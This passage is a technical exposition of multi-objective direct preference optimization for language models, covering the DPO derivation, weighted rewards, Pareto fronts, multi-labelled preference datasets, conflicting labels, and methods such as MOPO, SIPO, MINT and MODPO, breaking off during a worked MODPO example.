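# Multi-objective direct preference optimization without reinforcement learning

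## Preference pairs, DPO and trade-offs between objectives

Direct preference optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of answers, one of which someone has judged better than the other. It trains the model with a classification loss and needs neither a separate model of human preferences nor reinforcement learning. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Multi-objective versions of DPO are for cases where people judge answers on more than one quality, most often helpfulness and harmlessness, and improving one tends to worsen the other.

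### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Training usually starts from a model that developers have already taught to follow instructions by supervised fine-tuning, that is, by having it imitate good example answers. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Developers typically sample two answers to the same prompt, and a labeler picks the better one. The result is a preference pair: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. (Many papers write $y_w$ and $y_l$, for winner and loser. The plus and minus signs keep the letter $w$ free for the weights on objectives.)

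To learn from such pairs one needs an assumption about how choices relate to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. Each answer has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a labeler prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

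The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, while a reward advantage of 1 gives 73% and an advantage of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to the rewards of all answers to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so preference pairs can determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

### The objective and its exact solution

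Given a reward, the obvious aim is a model whose answers score highly. The reward is an estimate, though, and a model that pursues it without restraint loses variety and ends up with text that scores well and reads badly. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} \right]$$

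The average of the log ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model.

This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y'|x)\; e^{\,r(x,y')/\beta}$$

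The best model's probability $\pi^*$ for each answer is the reference model's probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, divided by a normalizer $Z(x)$, also called the partition function, that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Solving this formula for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z$. When this is substituted into the objective, the reference model cancels, leaving $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

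Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% under the reference model and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal probabilities are about 28%, 38% and 34%. With $\beta = 0.5$, they are about 7%, 27% and 66%, so the answer that was least likely under the reference model becomes the most likely because it has the highest reward.

With real language the formula is of no direct use, because $Z(x)$ sums over every text the model could produce.

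### From the solution to the DPO loss

The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to the pairs and then searches for $\pi^*$ by trial and error. DPO runs the formula backwards. If every reward has an optimal model, then every model is optimal for some reward, namely

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\log\pi^*(y|x) - \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

Now substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the answer, so it appears once with a plus sign, for the preferred answer, and once with a minus sign, for the rejected one. It cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can evaluate, and fitting a trainable model $\pi_\theta$ to the labelers' choices by maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

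$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y^+) - h_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the model in training and two from the frozen reference. Training requires no new text generation and no separate reward model. Instead, the two models define an implicit reward, $h_\theta(x,y)$, which can be computed for any answer. In the three-answer example with $\beta=1$, the implicit rewards of the second and third answers are about 0.23 and 1.23. Their difference is 1, as it should be, because the same constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ is subtracted from both.

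The derivation shows that the DPO loss is minimized by the same $\pi^*$ that RLHF aims for, provided that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs cover the possible answers and the network is flexible enough. With a finite dataset, the loss only constrains the answers that appear in it. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores whatever the policy currently writes, including kinds of answers that no labeler saw. This provides information that DPO lacks, but it also gives the policy more opportunities to exploit errors in the reward model.

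### Several objectives and one weighted sum

A single label per pair doesn't show how the labeler weighed different qualities. Two labelers can agree on which answer is more helpful and which is safer and still disagree on which is better, because they weigh the two qualities differently. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each labeler's overall reward is a weighted sum of the same underlying rewards, training on everyone's combined reward is equivalent to training with the average of their weights. If half the labelers put a weight of 0.9 on helpfulness and half put 0.1, the model is trained for a weight of 0.5, which none of them holds.

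The alternative is to collect a judgment for each objective and keep the rewards apart, as $r_1, \dots, r_n$. Preference weights $w = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$, which are non-negative and sum to one, state how much each objective counts. Linear scalarization turns the rewards back into one by adding them up in those proportions:

$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y), \qquad \pi_w(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\right)$$

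The second formula is the exact solution above with the weighted reward in place of the single one. Doubling all the weights would have the same effect as halving $\beta$, so requiring them to sum to one keeps the balance between objectives separate from how far the model may move from the reference model.

Zhong and colleagues also proved that shifting any $r_i$ by an amount that depends only on the prompt leaves $\pi_w$ unchanged, so it does not matter that preference data cannot determine these per-prompt constants. The scale of each reward does affect $\pi_w$. If one reward model's scores spread ten times as widely as another's, a weight of 0.5 on each gives the first nearly all the influence. For this reason, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) rescale every reward to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one in *Rewards-in-Context*. Not everyone does this, so the same weights can represent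 quite different trade-offs in different papers.

Weighted sums are the default way to combine objectives, but *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists several alternatives, including weights that change during training, Lagrangian methods, and Tchebycheff scalarization, which minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score.

### Pareto fronts, empirical fronts and hypervolume

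With more than one objective there is usually no best model, only a set of defensible ones. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A model that no other dominates is Pareto optimal, and the scores of all such models form the Pareto front. Suppose four models have these average scores:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
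| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 3 |

B dominates D, and none of A, B and C dominates another, so A, B and C make up the front. Linear scalarization selects A when the weight on helpfulness is below one third, B when it is between one third and two thirds, and C above that. Eleven evenly spaced weights from 0 to 1 would pick A four times, B three times and C four times. Real training has a continuum of possible models, so the results bunch together rather than coincide. Weighted sums are known to give an uneven spread of trade-offs even when the weights are evenly spaced, and Lee, Cho and Park (2026) cite a 1997 result to that effect in *Which Preferences to Train On?*.

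Weighted sums can also miss points altogether. If a model E at (2.5, 3) replaces B, neither A nor C dominates E, yet no weight selects it. At a weight of 0.5, A and C both score 3 and E scores 2.75. Allowing models to randomize solves this problem, because a system that answers half the time as A and half the time as C scores (2.5, 3.5) on average, which dominates E. Zhong and colleagues use this construction to prove that weighted sums can reach the entire front, provided the language model can represent any probability distribution over answers. They consider that condition easy to satisfy, but it seems to me an idealization for a 7-billion-parameter model in which training adjusts only a small set of added parameters. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) has matching results for reinforcement learning in general, showing that linear scalarization finds every Pareto-optimal solution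 when behavior is randomized but may not when it is deterministic.

Nobody can observe the true front of a language model. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that better data, another starting point or other training settings might always improve on the models at hand. Experimenters instead estimate an empirical front by training or configuring a method at a range of weights and scoring the resulting models. To compare two methods, they plot both empirical fronts, with everything else held constant, and see which lies further out. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adds the KL divergence from the reference model as a further objective when comparing fronts, because a slightly higher reward may not be worth a much larger departure from that model.

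Fronts often cross, which makes them hard to compare directly, so hypervolume reduces each front to one number. It is the total area covered by the rectangles between a reference point and each model's scores, counting overlaps once. The reference point is chosen to be worse than every model on every objective. With three objectives, the area becomes a volume. From a reference point of (0, 0), models A, B and C cover $1\times5 + 2\times4 + 1\times2 = 15$. D adds nothing because it lies inside B's rectangle.

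The choice of reference point can change which method scores higher. Suppose a rival method produces a single balanced model at (3.9, 4) and no extreme ones. With the reference point at (0, 0), its hypervolume is 15.6, against 15 for the three-model front. With the reference point at (−1, −1), its hypervolume is 24.5, against 25, because a more distant reference point gives more credit for extreme models. Lee and colleagues set theirs at the worst score that any compared method reached on each objective, minus a tenth of the range. That is reasonable, but dropping a weak baseline can then change every other method's hypervolume, and hypervolumes from different papers are not comparable. In some papers lower is even better, as in Rame and colleagues, who measure the area between the front and an ideal point.

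### Multi-objective PPO

The established way to obtain a front is multi-objective PPO, which many papers call MORLHF. Developers first fit one reward model per objective, using the Bradley–Terry likelihood where the data consist of pairs. They then pick a weight vector $w$ and train the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. In each round, the language model answers a batch of prompts, and each answer's reward is the sum of its reward-model scores, weighted by $w$, minus the KL penalty. PPO then raises the probability of answers that did better than expected and lowers that of the others, while limiting the size of each update. The expected score comes from a value function, a predictor trained alongside the language model. Each run produces a model for one weight vector, so developers repeat the PPO training for each new one.

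Training a separate model for each weight vector takes a lot of compute. A grid in steps of 0.1 has 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four. Coarse grids are risky because, as Rame and colleagues note, small changes in preference can produce large changes in the best solution. Each model on the grid must also be stored and maintained. Lee and colleagues spent about 102 GPU hours on eleven PPO runs with a 7-billion-parameter model. They also used PPO to train a single model that takes the objective weights in its prompt, which took about 9 hours. Much of the compute therefore comes from repeating the training for each weight vector, not from reinforcement learning itself. Training a single model this way was not standard when the first multi-objective versions of DPO appeared in 2023.

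PPO-based training was also criticized as unstable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the instability to the normalizer $Z(x)$. Leaving it out does not change which model is best, but it makes the training signal noisy, and PPO compensates with a value function that is itself hard to train. Zhou and colleagues argue that having several objectives makes matters worse, since the rewards usually conflict and the developer needs a series of training runs instead of one.

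DPO needs no value function, sampling or separate reward model, which made it an obvious candidate for training on several objectives, but it does not extend to them by itself. Applying the loss directly to $r_w$ would require pairs labeled by people who weigh the objectives exactly according to $w$, and new labels for every $w$. In practice, labelers provide one ranking per objective, and the rankings may disagree. $Z(x)$ still cancels for the weighted reward, but the label on any given pair reflects only one component of that reward. MODPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, accounts for the remaining components with a margin inside the sigmoid.

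## Datasets labelled on several dimensions, and pairs whose labels conflict

Most multi-objective DPO experiments use a few public datasets in which people or language models judged answers on each objective separately. The judging method and the way researchers turned the judgments into pairs affect how often the labels for two objectives conflict.

### The main datasets

BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two overlapping datasets from one research group, give two answers to each safety-sensitive prompt and rank them separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to make a bomb, where instructions would be more helpful and a refusal would be more harmless. Papers use the two dataset names almost interchangeably. For instance, in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*,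 Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train on a "BeaverTails-10K" subset that its publishers distribute as PKU-SafeRLHF-10K.

UltraFeedback contains about 64,000 prompts with four answers each, and a language model rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Human annotators scored the answers in Nvidia's HelpSteer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. HelpSteer2 keeps those five scores, but HelpSteer3 has direct comparisons of overall quality, which makes it less useful for training on several objectives.

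### From ratings to pairs

DPO needs pairs, so researchers compare the ratings of two answers to the same prompt. Four answers make six pairs. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, go through all six for each UltraFeedback objective and drop a pair from an objective's dataset when the two scores tie. Suppose four answers have these scores:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
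|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 1 |

B and C tie on helpfulness, and A and B tie on truthfulness, so each objective has five usable pairs. Four pairs are ranked on both objectives. One of them, A against C, conflicts because A is more helpful and C is more truthful. The conflict rate is 25% of these four pairs, or 17% of all six.

The conversion discards the size of each difference. A beats B on helpfulness by one point and beats D by three, but DPO receives the same label for both pairs. Dropping ties can also shrink a dataset a lot. Li and colleagues used only HelpSteer pairs that differed in both correctness and verbosity and fit within 512 tokens, which left 970 training examples.

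### Why labels disagree

The labels on a pair can conflict because the objectives themselves conflict, as in the bomb example, where a more useful answer does more harm. They can also conflict because labelers make mistakes, or because a researcher uses a crude proxy for an objective.

Noise alone can make labels conflict, and the Bradley–Terry model can estimate how often. Suppose one answer's true reward is higher than another's by 1 on both objectives. Each label then has a 73% chance of favoring the better answer. If the errors are independent, the two labels disagree $2 \times 0.73 \times 0.27 \approx 39\%$ of the time. With a difference of 2 on both objectives they still disagree 21% of the time, and with no difference they disagree half the time. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases from real conflict between the objectives with one label per objective, so they would need several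 labelers for each pair.

Chen and colleagues' summarization data show how a stand-in measure can create conflict between labels. Each example has a Reddit post, two summaries and a human judgment of which summary is better. The researchers added conciseness as a second objective by labelling the shorter summary as the more concise one. Of the resulting 92,858 examples, 60% conflict fully, which means that annotators preferred the longer summary. A longer summary may be better because it covers more of the post, and a person judging conciseness might not mark it down for that. The rule also treats a one-word difference in length the same as a fifty-word difference.

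Li and colleagues count the more verbose answer in a HelpSteer pair as better on verbosity. If they had rewarded brevity, the correctness and verbosity labels would agree on every pair where they now conflict, and vice versa.

### How common conflict is

Li and colleagues count a pair as conflicting if any two objectives rank it in opposite orders. The table shows their conflict rates and the rate for the Reddit data, next to the rate expected if each label were a coin flip, $1 - 2^{1-n}$ for $n$ objectives.

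| Dataset | Objectives | Conflicting pairs | Coin-flip labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 2 | 53.83% | 50% |
| Reddit summaries (quality, length) | 2 | 60% | 50% |
| HelpSteer | 3 | 11.86% | 75% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 15.89% | 87.5% |
| HelpSteer | 5 | 17.94% | 93.75% |

The BeaverTails figure is only slightly above what two unrelated labels would give, so across the whole dataset the rankings are closer to independent than to opposed. Li and colleagues, however, take it as a sign of strong conflict. The rankings may still be strongly opposed on some prompts and agree on others. In HelpSteer, an answer that does well on one attribute usually does well on the others, which lowers the conflict rates, and ties probably lower them further.

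Lee and colleagues compare the agreement between reward models with the 50% expected by chance. They had pairs of reward models rank answers from a model trained on neither objective. On dialogue, the two reward models agreed less than half the time. On Reddit summaries, they agreed close to 50% of the time, and Lee and colleagues describe these objectives as barely conflicting. The Pareto fronts for summaries were short, and their method produced nearly identical answers at every weighting of the objectives.

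Conflict rates also depend on which answers one compares. In *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found conflict in 50–60% of the pairs they selected for PKU-SafeRLHF, 29–44% for UltraFeedback and 58–80% for HelpSteer. The HelpSteer rate is several times the one Li and colleagues found. But the models in training wrote new answers for these pairs, and Vu and colleagues selected the pairs whose labels should change the model most, so their rates do not describe the original datasets.

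*Hummer* (2024) measures conflict by how much further training on one dimension lowers performance on the others, a metric called Alignment Dimension Conflict. The paper also presents a dataset designed to have little conflict.

### What conflicting pairs do in training

Li and colleagues tested the effect on training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with MODPO and with DPO soups, which trains one model per objective and averages their parameters. As the share of conflicting pairs rose, the fronts moved inward, to lower scores, on both BeaverTails and HelpSteer. At 90%, the DPO soups front was close to the scores of the model before preference training. However, the fronts from low-conflict data were narrower, so changing the weights on the objectives made less difference to the scores.

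On a conflicting pair, the two DPO losses are $-\log\sigma(z)$ and $-\log\sigma(-z)$, where $z$ is the difference in implicit reward between the two answers. Li and colleagues correctly write that adding these losses sets up opposing updates, but they wrongly describe the losses as each other's negatives. If the weights sum to 1, the weighted sum of the losses is smallest when $\sigma(z)$ equals the weight on the first objective. With equal weights, this happens at $z=0$, where the relative probability of the two answers is the same as in the reference model.

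### Turning several labels into one

Many developers choose one label per pair before training so that they can use ordinary DPO. The simplest way is to add up the scores. In the four-answer example the totals are 8, 7, 9 and 3, so C beats A, which resolves the conflict. Adding the scores fixes the trade-off at one helpfulness point for one truthfulness point, so a developer who wants a different trade-off has to relabel the data and train again. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that training on a single combined signal tends to favor whichever objective is easiest to improve.

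Summing scores has so far performed only slightly worse than keeping them in separate datasets. Vári-Kakas and colleagues compared DPO on summed UltraFeedback scores with DPO on four separate, equally weighted datasets, using a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. A language model judged the answers against the best-rated answer in UltraFeedback. On helpfulness, wins exceeded losses by 16.9 percentage points with summed scores and 19.1 with separate datasets, compared with 17.7 before training. Neither method improved significantly on the starting model for any objective, so the experiment is weak evidence about which is better.

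Developers can also keep only the pairs on which all objectives agree. In the example, this leaves A over D, B over D and C over D. The model learns to avoid D but gets no guidance on choosing between A, B and C, where the objectives conflict. On BeaverTails this filter would remove more than half the data, and each additional objective removes more.

Vu and colleagues argue that conflicting pairs contain useful information and that removing them can make the model worse. Their method, OGC-DPO, treats each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate question for annotators. It selects the questions whose answers should change the model most, whether or not the objectives conflict. With 1,800 labels on PKU-SafeRLHF, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 6.74 on the lower of its two average rewards, compared with 5.43 when the questions were chosen at random. The gains on UltraFeedback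 and HelpSteer were much smaller, and often within the variation between evaluation runs.

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, combine a helpfulness ranking and a safety label with a rule that puts safety first. Under this rule, called BFPO, the best answer is safe and helpful, followed by one that is safe but unhelpful. A harmful answer with little useful content comes next, and a harmful answer with detailed content is worst. Helpfulness thus counts for a safe answer and against a harmful one. For each pair, let $s_h$ be 1 if the more helpful answer is safe and 0 if it is not, and let $s_l$ be the same for the less helpful answer. The label is

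$$g = \tfrac{3}{2}s_h - \tfrac{1}{2}s_l - \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, the four possible cases are:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Label $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Harmful | 1.25 |
| Safe | Safe | 0.75 |
| Harmful | Harmful | −0.25 |
| Harmful | Safe | −0.75 |

A positive label favors the more helpful answer, and a negative label favors the less helpful one. The ranking requires a positive $\alpha$, although the paper at one point recommends negative values. BFPO replaces DPO's sigmoid with a squared error, which pulls the difference between the two answers' log ratios toward $g/\beta$.

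Zhang and colleagues prove that BFPO is equivalent to reinforcement learning on the product of a safety term and a helpfulness term, rather than on a weighted sum. They report the same level of safety as methods that rely heavily on human labor, with less than 10% of the computation and annotation. But the constants in the formula fix the trade-off, so BFPO produces one model rather than a set of models with different trade-offs. Its yes-or-no safety label also treats a slightly risky answer the same as a dangerous one.

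Keeping one dataset per objective preserves every ranking without fixing how much weight each objective gets. But the datasets don't record how much better one response is than the other, and the training method has to handle conflicts between labels. Developers also have to track which label belongs to which objective. Zhang and colleagues found that DPO on a simple mixture of helpfulness and safety data can produce a model that refuses a harmless coding request but answers a harmful one.

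### A test with a known front

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, compares several of these options on a toy problem that is simple enough for the true front to be known. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) reports the same test. The prompt $x$ and the answer $y$ are both numbers between 0 and 1, and there are two sets of rewards:

$$\text{Set A:}\quad r_1 = e^x + \sqrt{y} - y, \qquad r_2 = -\sin x - y^2$$

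$$\text{Set B:}\quad r_1 = (x+y)^2, \qquad r_2 = \log\frac{1+x}{1+y}$$

Agnihotri drew random prompts and pairs of answers, labelled the pairs using Bradley–Terry probabilities, and trained with DPO on four datasets. One had labels from $r_1$, one had labels from $r_2$, one kept only the pairs on which those labels agreed, and one had labels from a weighted sum of the two rewards. All four runs missed large parts of the true Pareto front. Picking the answer with the highest $r_1$ among those whose $r_2$ was above a threshold came close to the front.

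The comparison is uneven because each DPO run produces one model for one reward, so no single run could cover a Pareto front. The constrained choice also used the true reward functions, while DPO had only noisy labels.

In set A, $r_2$ is highest at $y=0$ and $r_1$ at $y=1/4$, so the front consists of the answers between them, and varying the weight moves the best answer across that whole range. In set B, $r_1$ always rises with $y$ and $r_2$ always falls, so every pair conflicts and the labels agree only when noise has flipped one of them. Both rewards in set B are convex, so any weighted sum is highest at $y=0$ or $y=1$ and, as with model E in the earlier example, misses the points in between. A constraint can reach those points, but randomizing between 0 and 1 gives higher rewards on average.

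Agnihotri attributes the agreeing-only result to the filter discarding every pair with a meaningful trade-off, but when labels are noisy, some of those pairs get agreeing labels and are kept. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the advantages of one answer over the other under the two rewards. If the labels are independent, the odds that both favor the first answer, rather than both favoring the second, are $e^{\Delta_1}e^{\Delta_2} = e^{\Delta_1+\Delta_2}$. These are the Bradley–Terry odds for the reward $r_1 + r_2$. With unlimited data, keeping only agreeing pairs therefore gives the same preferences as adding the two rewards with equal weights. The filter still leaves less data to train on and removes the choice of weights. As the labels get less noisy, fewer pairs with a real conflict get agreeing labels, so the filtered data contains less information about those conflicts.

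### MOPO: thresholds instead of weights

Agnihotri's own method, MOPO (multi-objective preference optimization), learns from preferences and also came close to the true front in the toy problem. It treats one objective as primary and requires the others to stay above thresholds $b_k$:

$$\max_\pi\; p_1(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad p_k(\pi) \ge b_k \;\text{ for } k = 2,\dots,n$$

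Here $p_k(\pi)$ is the probability that an answer from $\pi$ beats an answer from the process that generated the data on objective $k$. Preference data provide estimates of these probabilities, so MOPO needs no reward models. Each constraint has a multiplier $\lambda_k$, which rises when the model falls short of the threshold. For given multipliers, the solution is

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[p_1(y|x) + \sum_{k=2}^{n}\lambda_k\, p_k(y|x)\Big]\right),$$

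where $p_k(y|x)$ is the chance that answer $y$ wins on objective $k$. MOPO then weights each answer in the data by $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and trains the model to imitate the answers in those proportions. It uses cautious, low estimates of the constrained probabilities, because a finite dataset can make a constraint look satisfied when it is not. At regular intervals it also replaces the reference model with an earlier copy of the model in training and resets the thresholds to a fraction of the levels reached.

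The exponent is again a weighted sum, with the multipliers in place of preference weights. The developer sets a minimum level, and the algorithm finds the weight that achieves it. A minimum may be easier to specify than a weight, but if the model can randomize, a weighted sum of the same preference probabilities can reach every trade-off that MOPO can. This weakens Agnihotri's argument that methods based on a single combined score are limited in principle.

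On Zephyr-7B, MOPO reached normalized rewards of 0.53 for helpfulness and 0.51 for harmlessness, compared with 0.35 and 0.33 for MODPO and 0.34 and 0.38 for DPO trained on pairs whose labels agree. When humor was added as a third objective, MOPO scored highest among the multi-objective methods on helpfulness (0.39) and humor (0.22), though models trained with reinforcement learning on either reward alone scored higher on that reward. MOPO's harmlessness score of 0.17 was below the 0.23 of PARM, which steers generation with one preference-aware reward model. These figures cover one setting per method, so they give little information about the whole Pareto front. Vári-Kakas and colleagues left MOPO out of their comparison because they consider it sensitive to its hyperparameters, but Agnihotri found stable results when varying two of them.

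### Replacing conflicting pairs

When answer *a* is more helpful and answer *b* is more harmless, Li and colleagues look for a new answer *c* that is more helpful and more harmless than either. The model can then learn to prefer *c* to both without any conflict between the objectives.

Their method, SIPO, has the model write these answers itself. It first uses DPO to train one model per objective. It then drafts answers by mixing those models' predictions at several weights, asks for suggestions on how to improve each draft, and has the models revise it. A filter keeps a revision only if it has a higher implicit reward than both original answers under every single-objective model and under several models merged from them. If several revisions pass, SIPO takes the one with the highest average reward. Finally, it trains the single-objective models further, with the new answer preferred to each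 of the originals.

Li and colleagues obtained 2,102 new answers from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails examples and 369 from 582 HelpSteer examples. With LLaMA-2-7B as the starting model, SIPO's Pareto front lay outside those of MODPO, DPO soups and weighted-loss DPO on both datasets. On BeaverTails, SIPO gained an average of 2.1 points in helpfulness reward and 3.0 in harmlessness reward. Removing the filter worsened the results more than removing the revision step.

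On HelpSteer, outside reward models scored the new answers higher than the better original on both objectives, by 6% on correctness and 27% on verbosity. On BeaverTails, the new answers were far more harmless but scored 0.4 lower on helpfulness than the more helpful originals. The helpfulness score was likely lower because the filter uses the implicit rewards of the models in training, which may differ from the outside models' scores. SIPO gave no benefit when the researchers replaced the conflicting pairs with non-conflicting ones.

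*MINT* (Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also generates new pairs, but ranks the candidates differently. For each turn in a conversation, it samples eight replies, and a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model scores each from 0 to 1 on task progress and emotional quality. MINT ranks the replies by the lower of their two scores, breaking ties by the sum. It then trains with ordinary DPO, using the highest-ranked reply as the preferred answer and the lowest-ranked as the rejected one. A reply that scores 0.55 on both objectives ranks above one that scores 0.9 and 0.3, even though its sum is lower. MINT drops turns in which the lower scores of the two selected replies differ by less than 0.25.

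The labels within a selected pair can still conflict. In this example the preferred reply is worse on the first objective, but the rule chooses it because its minimum score is higher. Tu and colleagues describe the rejected reply as the most lopsided candidate, but a reply that is poor on both objectives can also have the lowest minimum, so some pairs train the model for general quality rather than balance.

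On 406 turns from held-out emotional-support conversations, MINT raised the average of the lower score for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.37 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.64, and both objectives improved. In price negotiations, with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and no supervised stage, the average rose from 0.583 to 0.657. MINT's advantage did not always last when the models conducted whole conversations. In emotional support, it stayed ahead of the supervised model over ten turns, but the original Llama model caught up by the fifth turn. In negotiation, its lead over the original Gemma model shrank from 0.077 on the opening turn to 0.001 over eight turns.

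The same Llama judge selected the training pairs and scored the results, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge. The main comparisons are with the starting models, not with DPO on pairs ranked by the sum of the scores, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from ranking by the minimum and how much from training on the best of eight replies.

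## MODPO: the other objectives as a margin in the DPO loss

MODPO (multi-objective direct preference optimization) keeps the preference pairs and their labels unchanged and modifies the DPO loss. Zhou and colleagues train on the preference pairs of one objective and use scores for the other objectives to set a margin in the loss for each pair. Each training run produces a model for one set of preference weights. In theory, this is the same model that multi-objective PPO would reach with those weights.

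### Deriving the loss

The weighted reward has an optimal model $\pi_w$, so the relation behind DPO holds for it as well:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z_w(x)$$

Labelers rank pairs on one objective at a time, so take an objective $k$ that has such pairs and solve the equation for its reward:

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z_w(x) - \sum_{i\neq k} w_i\, r_i(x,y)\right)$$

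The labels for objective $k$ follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward $r_k$, so this expression can go straight into that model, where $\beta\log Z_w(x)$ cancels as it does in DPO. The remaining unknowns are the model and the rewards for the other objectives. Zhou and colleagues estimate those rewards beforehand, as $\hat r_i$, and fit a trainable model $\pi_\theta$ by maximum likelihood on $\mathcal{D}_k$, the pairs for objective $k$:

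$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}_k}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{z - m}{w_k}\right)\right]$$

$$z = h_\theta(x,y^+) - h_\theta(x,y^-), \qquad m = \sum_{i\neq k} w_i\big(\hat r_i(x,y^+) - \hat r_i(x,y^-)\big)$$

The first quantity, $z$, is the difference between the two answers in implicit reward, $h_\theta = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and DPO has $z$ alone inside the sigmoid. MODPO subtracts the margin $m$, the weighted difference between the same two answers' rewards on the other objectives. If the preferred answer also scores higher on those objectives overall, $m$ is positive and $z$ has to be larger before the loss becomes small. If the rejected answer scores higher, $m$ is negative, and a small or even negative $z$ can be enough.

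The factor $1/w_k$ corrects for scale. The model's implicit reward represents the weighted sum of the rewards, in which objective $k$ has weight $w_k$. Subtracting the other objectives' share leaves $w_k r_k$, and dividing by $w_k$ recovers $r_k$, the reward that the labels reflect. When $w_k = 1$, the margin is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO.

Zhou and colleagues prove that a fixed margin does not limit what the model can learn. For any function $g(x,y)$, one can write every reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - g$ for some model $\pi$, up to a constant for each prompt. This is because adding $g$ to the reward gives another reward, which has its own optimal model $\pi$. That reward equals $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ up to the constant, and subtracting $g$ gives the stated form.

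### An example with two answers

Suppose labelers prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time when they judge helpfulness and 20% of the time when they judge harmlessness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gaps between A and B are $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ for helpfulness and $\ln(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$ for harmlessness. With equal weights, A's weighted reward is higher by $0.5\times2.20 - 0.5\times1.39 = 0.405$, so the optimal model should favor A slightly.

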